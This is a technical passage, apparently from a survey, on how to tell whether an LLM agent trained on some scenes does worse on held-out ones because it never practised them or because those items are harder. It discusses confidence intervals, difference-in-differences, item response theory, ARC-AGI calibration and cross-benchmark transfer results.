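Publishing a score and an item count for every scene lets readers apply their own weights, but they may mistake chance variation in small scenes for real differences. In the ALFWorld results, GRPO scores 77 per cent on the lamp chore and Skill0.5 scores 69 per cent, a difference of one item. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, reports an interval for each domain to reduce this risk. Domains with fewer tasks have wider intervals, and scores in some of these domains also varied more when the same model was run again.

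A scene-level bootstrap gives a single interval that reflects the variation between scenes. A program draws as many scenes as the test contains, with replacement, keeps all the items in each scene it draws and calculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95 per cent of the averages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical version, which also resamples the items within each cluster (here, each scene) and gives more conservative intervals.

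The method fails when there are very few scenes. With only notes at 46 per cent and payments at 30, every draw contains notes twice, payments twice or one of each, so the average can only be 46, 30 or 38. The interval can never extend beyond the two original scores. Qiu found that such intervals, which should contain the true SWE-bench score 95 per cent of the time, did so 91 per cent of the time with eight repositories, 53 per cent with two and never with one.

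Qiu's alternative is to estimate r from other systems' results on the full benchmark and multiply the ordinary margin by √(1 + (m − 1)r). With r taken from ten earlier SWE-bench entries, the intervals for tests concentrated on a few repositories were right 94 to 95 per cent of the time, even when a test used a single repository. A team could do the same for AppWorld with earlier agents' results on all nine apps. But r varied a lot between SWE-bench entries, from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90 per cent. It may also be higher for an agent trained on only some of the apps, if the training helps much more with some new apps than with others.

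## How can a new scene be told apart from a harder one?

Measuring an ID-OOD gap precisely does not show what causes it. The agent may do worse on held-out scenes because it never trained on them, or because their items would be harder for any agent. In the six-app benchmark, the trained agent passed 60 per cent of the ID items and 38 per cent of the OOD items. If payments items tend to need more look-ups than email items, part of that 22-point gap would remain even if the agent had trained thoroughly on the payments app. Held-out scenes can also be easier than the training scenes, and then the gap can be zero even though the agent does worse on the held-out scenes than it would have if it had trained on them.

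A random split largely avoids a difference in difficulty between training and test data, because chance spreads the hard items over both. Splitting by scene removes that protection. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add that designers who split this way must also ask whether the shift is solvable at all, since no model can generalise to test data that have nothing in common with its training data. A very low OOD score may therefore result from the split rather than from a weakness in the model.

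### Models that trained on neither side

An easy check is to run models that have not trained on the benchmark. If they also score lower on the held-out scenes, the reason can't be that they trained only on the other scenes.

Fang and colleagues tested four large models this way, using the same prompts, tools and turn limits as for their own trained agents. They published the scores but not the gaps shown in this table. A negative gap means the model did better on the held-out side.

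| Model | AppWorld gap | FTRL gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, untrained on the benchmark | 7.2 | −21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, untrained on the benchmark | 12.3 | −5.5 |
| GLM-5.2, untrained on the benchmark | 3.4 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, untrained on the benchmark | 14.6 | −16.7 |
| Mean of these four | 9.4 | −11.7 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO | 1.5 | −25.6 |
| 9-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO | 9.7 | −22.5 |

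On AppWorld, the 9-billion-parameter agent scores 9.7 points lower on tasks that need Amazon or Gmail. The four untrained models lose almost as much on average, so most of the drop may be due to harder tasks rather than the agent's lack of practice with those apps. On FTRL, all four untrained models do better on the held-out subjects, so the trained agents' high OOD scores there are at least partly due to easier questions.

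AppWorld calls its ID test set "Normal" and its OOD test set "Challenge", which also suggests a difference in difficulty. *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard page hosted at Princeton, explicitly describes the two sets as differing in this way.

The correction is rough, though. Subtracting the mean of 9.4 from the smaller agent's gap leaves about −8 points, which would implausibly mean that keeping Amazon and Gmail out of training helped the agent use them. Chance may explain some of this, since each AppWorld gap has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The tasks that are hard for the four large models may also differ from those that are hard for a small one.

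The large models' gaps also depend on their training data. If it covered Amazon and Gmail particularly well, the gaps understate how hard the Challenge tasks are for a model without that training. If it included AppWorld's public training tasks, which never use those two apps, the models' ID scores are too high and the gaps overstate the difficulty. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

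The agent's backbone before training is a better probe, because it has the same size and prior knowledge. Fang and colleagues do not report scores for untrained Qwen3.5, the backbone of both their agents.

### Comparing the gains

With scores from before and after training, a team can compare the two gains. Economists call this a difference-in-differences:

D = (OOD after − OOD before) − (ID after − ID before)

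For the six-app agent, D = (38 − 26) − (60 − 30) = −18. The gap was 4 points before training and grew by 18 during it. If the two sides would have gained equally from equal practice, those 18 points are the effect of not practising notes and payments. The four scores cannot confirm that assumption.

D can reveal a problem that the final gap doesn't show. In the web-agent study by Vattikonda and colleagues, the final gap on MiniWoB++ was only 4 points, but D is about −11.

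D can also be measured from a rival method, such as GRPO, to show whether ToolCompass adds more on new apps or on familiar ones. On AppWorld, D is 7.9 − 12.3 = −4.4 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.9 − 7.3 = +1.5 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that ToolCompass adds more on either kind of app. They also don't measure how well GRPO's own gains carry over to new apps.

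### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

D becomes misleading when a score approaches 100 per cent. Suppose training raises an agent's ID score from 85 to 97 per cent and its OOD score from 50 to 75. Training has removed four fifths of the ID failures and only half of the OOD failures. But the ID score had only 15 points left to gain, so D is 25 − 12 = +13, which suggests that the agent improved more on the scenes it hadn't practised.

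Converting a pass rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), stretches differences near 0 and 1. In log-odds, the ID score rises by 1.74 and the OOD score by 1.10, so D is −0.64 and its sign reverses.

The choice of scale also matters when scores are not near the ceiling. In Park and Kwon's ScienceWorld experiment, training raised the ID score by 44 points and the OOD score by only 20, but both scores roughly tripled. In log-odds, the gains were 1.93 for ID and 1.35 for OOD. A claim that an agent "gained less" on new scenes is safer if it holds on more than one scale. Here it holds in points and log-odds but not as a ratio.

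Scores near zero can hide a difference in difficulty. An untrained model may fail every item because it doesn't know the required command format, even if some items are easy. If it scores zero on both sides of the split, the starting gap is zero even when one side is much harder.

### The easy-to-hard experiment

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* trains on easier groups of tasks and tests on harder ones. It puts three of ALFWorld's six chores in each group. The easy chores are placing an object, cleaning an object and then placing it, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard chores are cooling an object, heating one, and moving two. The test has 73 easy tasks and 61 hard ones. The experiment divides ScienceWorld's 30 kinds of task similarly.

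The main model is Ministral 3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. One version trained on a scripted expert's successful runs on easy tasks. A second version trained on the same runs, with two similar runs added to each prompt so that it could learn to use worked examples. In the test, a search program gave the second version two examples from the same group as the task, so on a hard task it saw runs of hard tasks.

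| Version of the model | ALFWorld easy | ALFWorld hard | ScienceWorld easy | ScienceWorld hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Fine-tuned on easy tasks | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned to use examples, and given matching ones | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

Fine-tuning alone left a gap of 64 points on ALFWorld. The untrained model's results don't help explain the gap, because it failed all 61 hard tasks and nearly all the easy ones. In the last row, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 54 of the 61 hard tasks once it was shown how similar ones are done, which means few of them are beyond its abilities. Most of the failures after fine-tuning alone probably occurred because the model had not learned the procedure.

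The 88.5 per cent score measures how well the agent learns a new chore from demonstrations, so it is not a score on unfamiliar chores in the same sense as 34.4 per cent. The agent had no training tasks from the hard chores, so the label OOD still applies, but it could consult 1,805 expert runs of those chores during the test. Learning from demonstrations is useful, but it won't help in a scene where nobody has recorded any.

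A follow-up with three random seeds varied what this agent could look up during the hard ALFWorld tasks.

| Available examples | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| All expert runs of hard chores | 91.8% |
| Five expert runs of each hard chore | 83.6% |
| The untrained model's own failed attempts at the test tasks | 60.7% |
| Expert runs of easy chores only | 41.5% |
| None | 30.6% |

Without examples, the agent did no better than the one with plain fine-tuning. Five demonstrations of each chore recovered most of the difference. The failed attempts contained no solutions, but they came from the test tasks and could have shown the agent where things were. That condition therefore resembles a second try.

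### Hard for whom?

The scripted expert's success rates seem to support the difficulty labels on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld. It solved 97.5 per cent of the easy ALFWorld training tasks and 62.2 per cent of the hard ones, but on ScienceWorld it solved 93.7 per cent of the easy tasks and 99.0 per cent of the hard ones.

The language model's results show the opposite pattern on both benchmarks. The untrained Ministral model, given four examples from a bank that covered both groups, completed 63.5 per cent of the easy ALFWorld tasks and 65.0 per cent of the hard ones. On ScienceWorld it completed 42.1 per cent of the easy tasks and 22.3 per cent of the hard ones. Tasks that are harder for a hand-written program are evidently not always harder for a language model, so a difficulty estimate from one kind of solver may not apply to another.

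Even two similar language models can give different results when used as probes. Without further training, Qwen 2.5-7B completed 29.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, while a version of the same size adapted for long inputs completed 5.2 per cent. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* raises the possibility that the standard version's training data included ALFWorld tasks or close variants.

### Training on the held-out scenes as well

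The most direct way to separate the two causes is to train a second agent on all the scenes and test it on the same OOD items. Its score there is a reference score, and it divides the gap into two parts:

ID score − OOD score = (ID score − reference score) + (reference score − OOD score)

The difference between the ID score and the reference score reflects difficulty, since the agents had practised the scenes in both cases. The difference between the reference score and the OOD score reflects missing practice, since both scores come from the same items. If the six-app team's reference agent passed 54 per cent of the notes and payments items, difficulty would account for 6 points of the gap and missing practice for 16. A low reference score may mean that the items are faulty or too hard to learn from the available training data.

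ALFWorld allows a rough version of this comparison. Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the easy chores alone, scored 86.3 per cent on easy tasks and 21.3 per cent on hard ones. After fine-tuning that apparently covered all six chores, the same model failed only about eight of the 134 tasks. Even if all eight failures were on hard tasks, it would have completed about 87 per cent of the hard group. The lack of training on the hard chores would then account for essentially the whole 65-point gap. The comparison is imperfect because training on all six chores also means training on more examples.

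Researchers used reference comparisons of this kind before language-model agents were common. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, compares each out-of-distribution score with an in-distribution score, usually obtained by rearranging the official split. *WILDS* chose the arrangement case by case because practical constraints often ruled out the ideal one. It also kept only datasets with large performance drops, so it can't show how common such drops are.

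For an agent benchmark, the main constraint is the supply of items. AppWorld has no training tasks for Amazon or Gmail, so a team would have to take some from the 417 test tasks, keeping the three variants of each scenario together. The six-app team could divide its 100 OOD items into five parts and train five reference agents, testing each on the part left out of its training. Each agent should still train on 160 items in total, because a higher reference score might otherwise come from having more training data. However, spreading 160 items over six apps leaves fewer for each app.

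### Swapping the held-out scenes

A team can also train one agent on scenes X and another on scenes Y, then test both agents on both sets. Write S(X, Y) for the score of the agent trained on X and tested on Y. The average cost of missing practice is

C = [S(X, X) − S(X, Y) + S(Y, Y) − S(Y, X)] / 2

A fixed difference in difficulty cancels out when the two agents' gaps are averaged, because it widens one gap and narrows the other by the same amount. Suppose the six-app team trains one agent on email, calendar and music, and it scores 62 per cent on those apps and 36 per cent on the other three. Another agent trains on shopping, notes and payments, and scores 50 per cent on those and 44 per cent on the first agent's apps. The gaps are 26 and 6 points, so missing practice lowers scores by an average of 16 points. The difference in difficulty adds 10 points to the first gap and subtracts 10 from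 the second.

One ALFWorld experiment swaps the examples instead of the training data. The untrained Ministral model received four examples from one group of chores or the other.

| Source of examples | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chores | 63.0% | 7.1% |
| Hard chores | 40.2% | 62.8% |

The two groups are equally difficult for the model when it has matching examples, but the easy tasks are 33 points easier when it has the wrong ones. The difference in difficulty therefore depends on the examples, and the formula's average of 39 points obscures the difference between a 23-point drop on easy tasks and a 56-point drop on hard ones. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* suggests that this happens because hard chores often contain steps from easy ones, so the model can learn much of an easy chore from an example of a hard one. Training on complex apps and testing on simple ones could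 produce the same asymmetry, which a team would miss if it ran the split in only one direction.

### Matching items

A team that can't afford more training runs can compare ID and OOD items of similar difficulty. The number of calls in a reference solution is a convenient measure of difficulty. In this invented breakdown of the six-app results, short items are those whose reference solutions have at most six calls.

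| Items | Short items passed | Long items passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 21 of 30 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 60% |
| OOD | 21 of 40 (53%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 38% |

If the ID set had the same mix of lengths as the OOD set, the agent's ID score would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 per cent. Length would account for 14 points of the 22-point gap, leaving 8. The estimate is shaky because it relies heavily on only ten long ID items.

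Length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. In ScienceWorld, the experimenters based step limits on how many steps the expert needed. The limit is 120 for boiling a substance and 90 for freezing one, both in the easy group, but only 50 for 10 of the 13 hard kinds of task. Matching by length would therefore compare some of the easiest procedures to learn with some of the hardest.

Human success rates reflect more than task length, but people and agents find different things difficult. A person may find it tedious to copy 40 dates without a mistake, while an agent does it easily. People also have years of practice with email and shopping apps, so their scores on those apps depend on familiarity as well as difficulty.

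### Item response theory

Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of each item from many test-takers' results. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI systems playing video games. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a system with ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

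Here b is the item's difficulty, and a system whose ability equals b passes half the time. The discrimination a measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If a is negative, better systems fail the item more often, which is a good reason to check the item for errors. A program estimates abilities and difficulties in turn, using the latest values of one to update the other, until both sets of estimates stabilise.

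A team could estimate the difficulty of each item in a scene split using systems that trained on neither side of the split. It would then hold those difficulties fixed and estimate the trained agent's ability separately on ID and OOD items. A lower ability on OOD items would suggest that the agent does worse without practice in those scenes, beyond what item difficulty explains.

For the six apps, the calculation can be simplified by treating all items on the same side of the split as equally difficult and setting a to 1, so that the log-odds of passing are θ − b. The untrained model scored 30 per cent on ID items and 26 per cent on OOD items, which makes the OOD items harder by 0.20 in log-odds. The trained agent passed 60 per cent of ID items, or log-odds of 0.41. Its predicted log-odds on OOD items are therefore 0.21, a pass rate of 55 per cent, but it passed only 38 per cent. Difficulty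 accounts for 5 points of the drop and missing practice for 17, close to the 4 and 18 from the difference-in-differences. The two methods' results would differ more if the scores were near 0 or 100 per cent.

The method needs results from many systems. The four untrained models on AppWorld would provide only four pass-or-fail results per task, far too few to estimate 585 difficulties. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also stress that the estimates depend on which systems and items are in the sample. If most of the systems had practised email and none had practised payments, the program would record the payments items as difficult, because b would combine the effect of missing practice with the items' own difficulty.

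### Calibration in ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Designers can instead match difficulty before anyone runs a model. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles, not an agent benchmark, but its designers did this unusually carefully. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: one public, one semi-private and one private.

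*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used human results to match the difficulty of its three evaluation sets. In the previous version of the benchmark, the public evaluation set had turned out to be easier than the private one, which made a drop between them hard to interpret. The designers tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts. They measured the share of people who fully solved each task, then assigned tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sets. Each task had only 2 to 10 attempts, so its own success rate is imprecise, but averaging over 120 tasks reduces the error. The training set was not matched in this way, and the designers put tasks there that most people found easy, so a drop from the training set to an evaluation set still mixes novelty with difficulty.

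In ARC-AGI-2, newly written tasks went mainly into the hidden sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public. The sets match in human difficulty but differ in how much a developer could have seen, as a test for overfitting requires. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a solver that scored 76.1 per cent on the public set and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private one. This gives little sign of overfitting, because a 3-point difference could easily be chance with 120 tasks in each set, and a restriction on the semi-private run also lowered its accuracy.

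The ARC Prize Foundation gave up this matching in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI, and are meant to be out-of-distribution. The foundation argues that a private set drawn from the same distribution as the public one is no longer enough, because a developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions. As evidence of exposure to the earlier puzzles, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

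The foundation checks the games' novelty separately from their difficulty. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For difficulty, the foundation tests the games on people and scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people. If people need 200 actions for one game and 50 for another, an agent can take more actions in the longer game without losing marks. This partly corrects for the private games being longer, but not for rules that people grasp at once and agents don't.

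## How far do trained agents' gains carry over to new scenes?

Some trained agents keep nearly all of their gain on new scenes, while others perform worse there than they did before training. The result depends largely on how the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* uses GRPO to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, TextCraft (a crafting game), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and BabyAI (a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow ball"). Each environment has its own commands and feedback, so each is a large scene.

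The first experiment used one environment at a time. The experimenters sorted the tasks into easy and hard groups by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did in eight attempts, then trained the model on only one group. The table shows its scores on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
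| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

The last column gives a kind of reference score that most scene splits lack. Training on easy tasks produced well over 90 per cent of the gain from training on hard tasks on WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, about three quarters on TextCraft, and about two thirds on SearchQA. The untrained scores are probably a little too low, because tasks that the model failed through bad luck were more likely to end up in the hard group. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained columns.

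The ALFWorld result looks very different from the 34.4 per cent on hard chores in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, where the hard group contained chores missing from training. For the ALFWorld result, the experimenters sorted individual tasks by score, so the same chore can appear in both the easy and hard groups. An agent that has practised heating an apple in an easy kitchen already knows the procedure when it has to heat something in a hard one.

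### Changed queries, tools, outputs and domain

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing one part of the setting at a time. In their framework, OpenAgent, a change can affect the user's query, the agent's possible actions (its tools), the observations the tools return, or the whole domain. They built a simulated map service with 12 tools, such as one that returns a place's coordinates from its name. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions, once by supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and tested it on 880 questions about other places.

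| Change at test time | What shifts | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Question buried in irrelevant chat | Query | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| A tool's name replaced by a random code | Action | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Order of look-ups reversed | Action | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Results in a new format | Observation | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| A tool's reply redirects the agent to another tool | Observation | 57.3% | 89.1% |
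| Medical service instead of map service | Domain | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Lv and colleagues ran the renaming and redirection tests on three tools separately, and the table averages the three results.

The last row comes closest to a held-out scene. The untrained model scored 29.3 per cent on the map service and 26.8 per cent on the medical one. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised these scores by 62 and 61 points respectively, which is almost complete transfer. Supervised fine-tuning raised them by 53 and 32 points.

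But the medical service has a counterpart for each of the 12 map tools, and the sequence of steps stays the same. For example, finding a place by its phone number becomes finding a clinic by its hotline. The reversed look-ups keep the map service but change the procedure. In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, and the coordinates led to its phone number. In the test, the name led to the phone number instead, and the tool descriptions reflected this. Both agents lost about half their accuracy on this test, and they found the new procedure much harder than the new domain.

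Reinforcement fine-tuning held up better than supervised fine-tuning in most tests, but not when irrelevant chat surrounded the question. In that case, the reinforcement-tuned agent lost 30 points and the supervised agent lost 7. The comparison also depends on when training stops. With the look-ups reversed, the supervised agent scored 15.1 per cent after 600 training steps and 39.7 per cent after 800.

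### New planning domains

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper failure when the rules change but the notation stays the same. Its problems are written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the available actions, the conditions for each action and the goal. The model has to write a complete plan at once, which a program then checks. The model gets no feedback along the way, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here, but the split holds out whole domains just as a scene split holds out whole scenes.

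A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was fine-tuned on planning problems from ten domains, such as loading a ferry and parking cars. It produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but no valid plans for 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase.

Three other versions also scored zero on the unseen domains. One trained on problems with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful names, and another used a more compact format for plans. The third used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the checker's output, and reached 78.1 per cent in the domains it had trained on.

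The model showed some transfer despite scoring zero. In the unseen domains, its plans followed PDDL's grammar and rarely violated the conditions for an action, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. A measure that gave credit for legal steps would have captured this transfer.

Belcamino and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence of a severe gap in their own setting, not a definitive statement about all fine-tuning. They tested one small model on two new domains, and they suggest that planning skills might transfer only after training on many more than ten domains.

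The two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase, may also be hard in themselves. Even on Satellite, one of the ten training domains, the trained model produced valid plans for only 16 per cent of problems. Training a second model on the two unseen domains would show how much of the drop comes from their difficulty. The untrained model earned too few rewards for reinforcement learning to start from it, so its score was probably close to zero too. The trained model's zero therefore doesn't mean that training did harm.

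### From one environment to another

In its second experiment, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* trains an agent in one of the five environments and tests it in all of them. Commands, feedback and subject matter all change at once between environments. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost after training.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
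|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the agents gained 41.5 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in other environments, about a twelfth as much. Fifteen of the 20 scores in those other environments rose, but many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance because each test set has only 90 to 400 tasks.

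The average also depends heavily on the BabyAI results. Agents trained in the other four environments gained an average of 10.6 points on BabyAI. Leaving BabyAI out of the tests reduces the average gain in environments the agents weren't trained in from 3.4 points to 1.7. BabyAI gives agents a list of the actions they can take, which may make it easy for them to apply general practice at acting in steps.

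Training an agent on one task can greatly improve its performance on a similar one. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score. Both environments require the agent to write search queries and pick out useful details from long results.

The largest loss was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. The paper attributes this loss to the agent having come to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions and struggling to produce valid actions without it. This can't fully explain the loss, because the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 15.3 to 28.4 on WebShop after the same BabyAI training.

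The experimenters also trained the larger model in two environments in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Calculated from the published scores, the average gain in the three remaining environments was 3.8 points, hardly more than after training in one environment. The order of training could matter more than the number of environments. An agent trained on WebShop and then ALFWorld scored 76.3 on BabyAI, whereas one trained in the reverse order scored 49.7, well below the untrained model's 67.0.

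Agents trained in one environment and then another usually lost little of what they had learned in the first. For example, one agent scored 86.5 on WebShop after training there, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft. Training in sequence was much better at preserving old skills than at producing skills that work in a new environment.

### The "generalization tax"

Liu and colleagues found mostly losses, whereas *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found mostly small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. They repeated each run with three random seeds. In their main comparison, all 12 scores from these tests fell after training, by 4.4 points on average.

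The two studies' different starting points probably explain part of the conflict. The original Llama model scored almost zero on WebShop and ScienceWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Later reinforcement learning on one of these could make the agent forget what it had recently learned on the other two. Only Sokoban was absent from all earlier fine-tuning, so it is the only strictly OOD test in this comparison.

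A second set of runs began instead with 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. Further training on ALFWorld or WebShop barely changed the Sokoban score, which went from 12.5 per cent to 14.0 and 12.8 per cent respectively. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, which looks like forgetting. But further training on WebShop also cut the ALFWorld score, from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent. These runs had included no ALFWorld practice, so forgetting recent fine-tuning can't account for every loss.

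The size of the loss differed between training environments. The table covers the runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, and its last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | Average length of an observation (characters) | Average length of an attempt (steps) | Gain at home | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
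| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that information-rich observations and tasks that need long plans in the training environment are associated with smaller losses. ScienceWorld and Sokoban have both properties, but WebShop has short tasks and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism and similar subject matter seemed to matter less. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the ScienceWorld score to 10.0 per cent, while training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle lowered it only to 13.0 per cent.

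With only four environments, two properties can easily match the ranking by chance, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The measure of planning is also rough. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it partly measures how often the starting model failed. Three of the four averages are also within two steps of each other.

A larger gain in the training environment does not always come with a larger loss in other environments, although that would be a simpler explanation for the results in the table. The team tested this explanation by training on Sokoban for twice as long. The gain on Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, above ALFWorld's 60.6, but the average loss in other environments was 4.7 points, still below ALFWorld's 6.7. The loss did grow with the extra training, as it did for ScienceWorld, so the amount of training seems to matter as well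 as the environment.

The team also changed one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as a remark in ALFWorld that the wall is painted blue. This raised the average outside score in all six pairs of runs, by 1 to 5 points. The losses became smaller but rarely disappeared, as only one of the 15 outside scores finished above its starting level.

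Letting the agent reason in words before each action often made a larger difference. An agent trained on ALFWorld with this reasoning scored 30.5 per cent on WebShop, compared with 1.0 per cent for one trained without it. The gap on ALFWorld was much smaller, so a team that looked only at its training environment could easily have dropped the reasoning to save time.

### Benchmarks from other teams

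Testing on another team's benchmark usually changes the tools, subject, task style and scoring together. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks from CoreCraft, a simulated computer-parts retailer where the agent handles customer support with 23 tools. A random split set aside another 150 CoreCraft tasks for testing, so these are in-distribution.

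| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, new tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The τ²-Bench tasks are close to CoreCraft's, since both involve serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon is a harder test of transfer because its tasks include marking students' assignments and managing computer clusters. The gain on Toolathlon was still about the same as on τ²-Bench, and more than half the gain on CoreCraft.

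Toolathlon has 108 tasks, and Mehta and colleagues ran each model on them three times. The trained model passed 19 tasks on all three runs, up from 10 before training. The reported standard deviations, 2.2 points before training and 0.6 after, measure variation between runs, not variation from the choice of tasks. If the two models' results on each task had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error from the choice of tasks would be at most about 6 points, so the 6.8-point gain would only just exceed it.

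Scores rose on all the reported outside benchmarks, which is better evidence of transfer than a gain on just one. However, the team works for Surge AI, which built CoreCraft, and the team reports results for only the retail part of τ²-Bench. The results support the claim that training on CoreCraft helped elsewhere, but they can't show that a simpler environment would have helped less, because the team trained in no other environment for comparison.

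Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared sources of training data instead of environments. In one experiment they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model 95 times, each time on 10,000 recorded runs from a different task source. Training on synthetic software-repair tasks raised the model's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified to 32.3 per cent, but it scored only 6.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Training on questions from a forum for computer users gave a lower score on the SWE-bench sample, 13.3 per cent, but a higher one on Terminal-Bench, 10.9 per cent. A source's score on one benchmark was therefore a poor guide to its value for another.

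Raoof and colleagues chose their training data using software repair tasks, Terminal-Bench and a set of 100 similar command-line tasks designed as a quick stand-in for Terminal-Bench. They ran five other benchmarks only at the end, covering code editing, function calls, medical records, general assistance and finance. They call these five OOD. The label means that the scores did not influence the choice of data, but the training data could still have contained similar tasks.

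The next table compares their final model with others trained from the same 32-billion-parameter backbone, Qwen3-32B. The last column is an average calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 7.5% | 24.6% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent (the team's own), 100,000 runs | 54.0% | 26.2% | 46.7% |
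| Nemotron-Terminal, 264,000 runs | 41.9% | 25.1% | 43.9% |
| Another team's data, 18,000 runs | 51.0% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Another team's data, 25,000 runs | 49.4% | 9.7% | 27.5% |

The model in the last row gained 20 points on software repair but only 3 on the outside benchmarks, while the Nemotron-Terminal model gained 13 on software repair and 19 on the outside benchmarks. Terminal-Bench predicted the outside results better here, since the four trained models rank in the same order on it as on the outside average. A single practised benchmark can therefore mislead readers about transfer, even when another predicts it fairly well.

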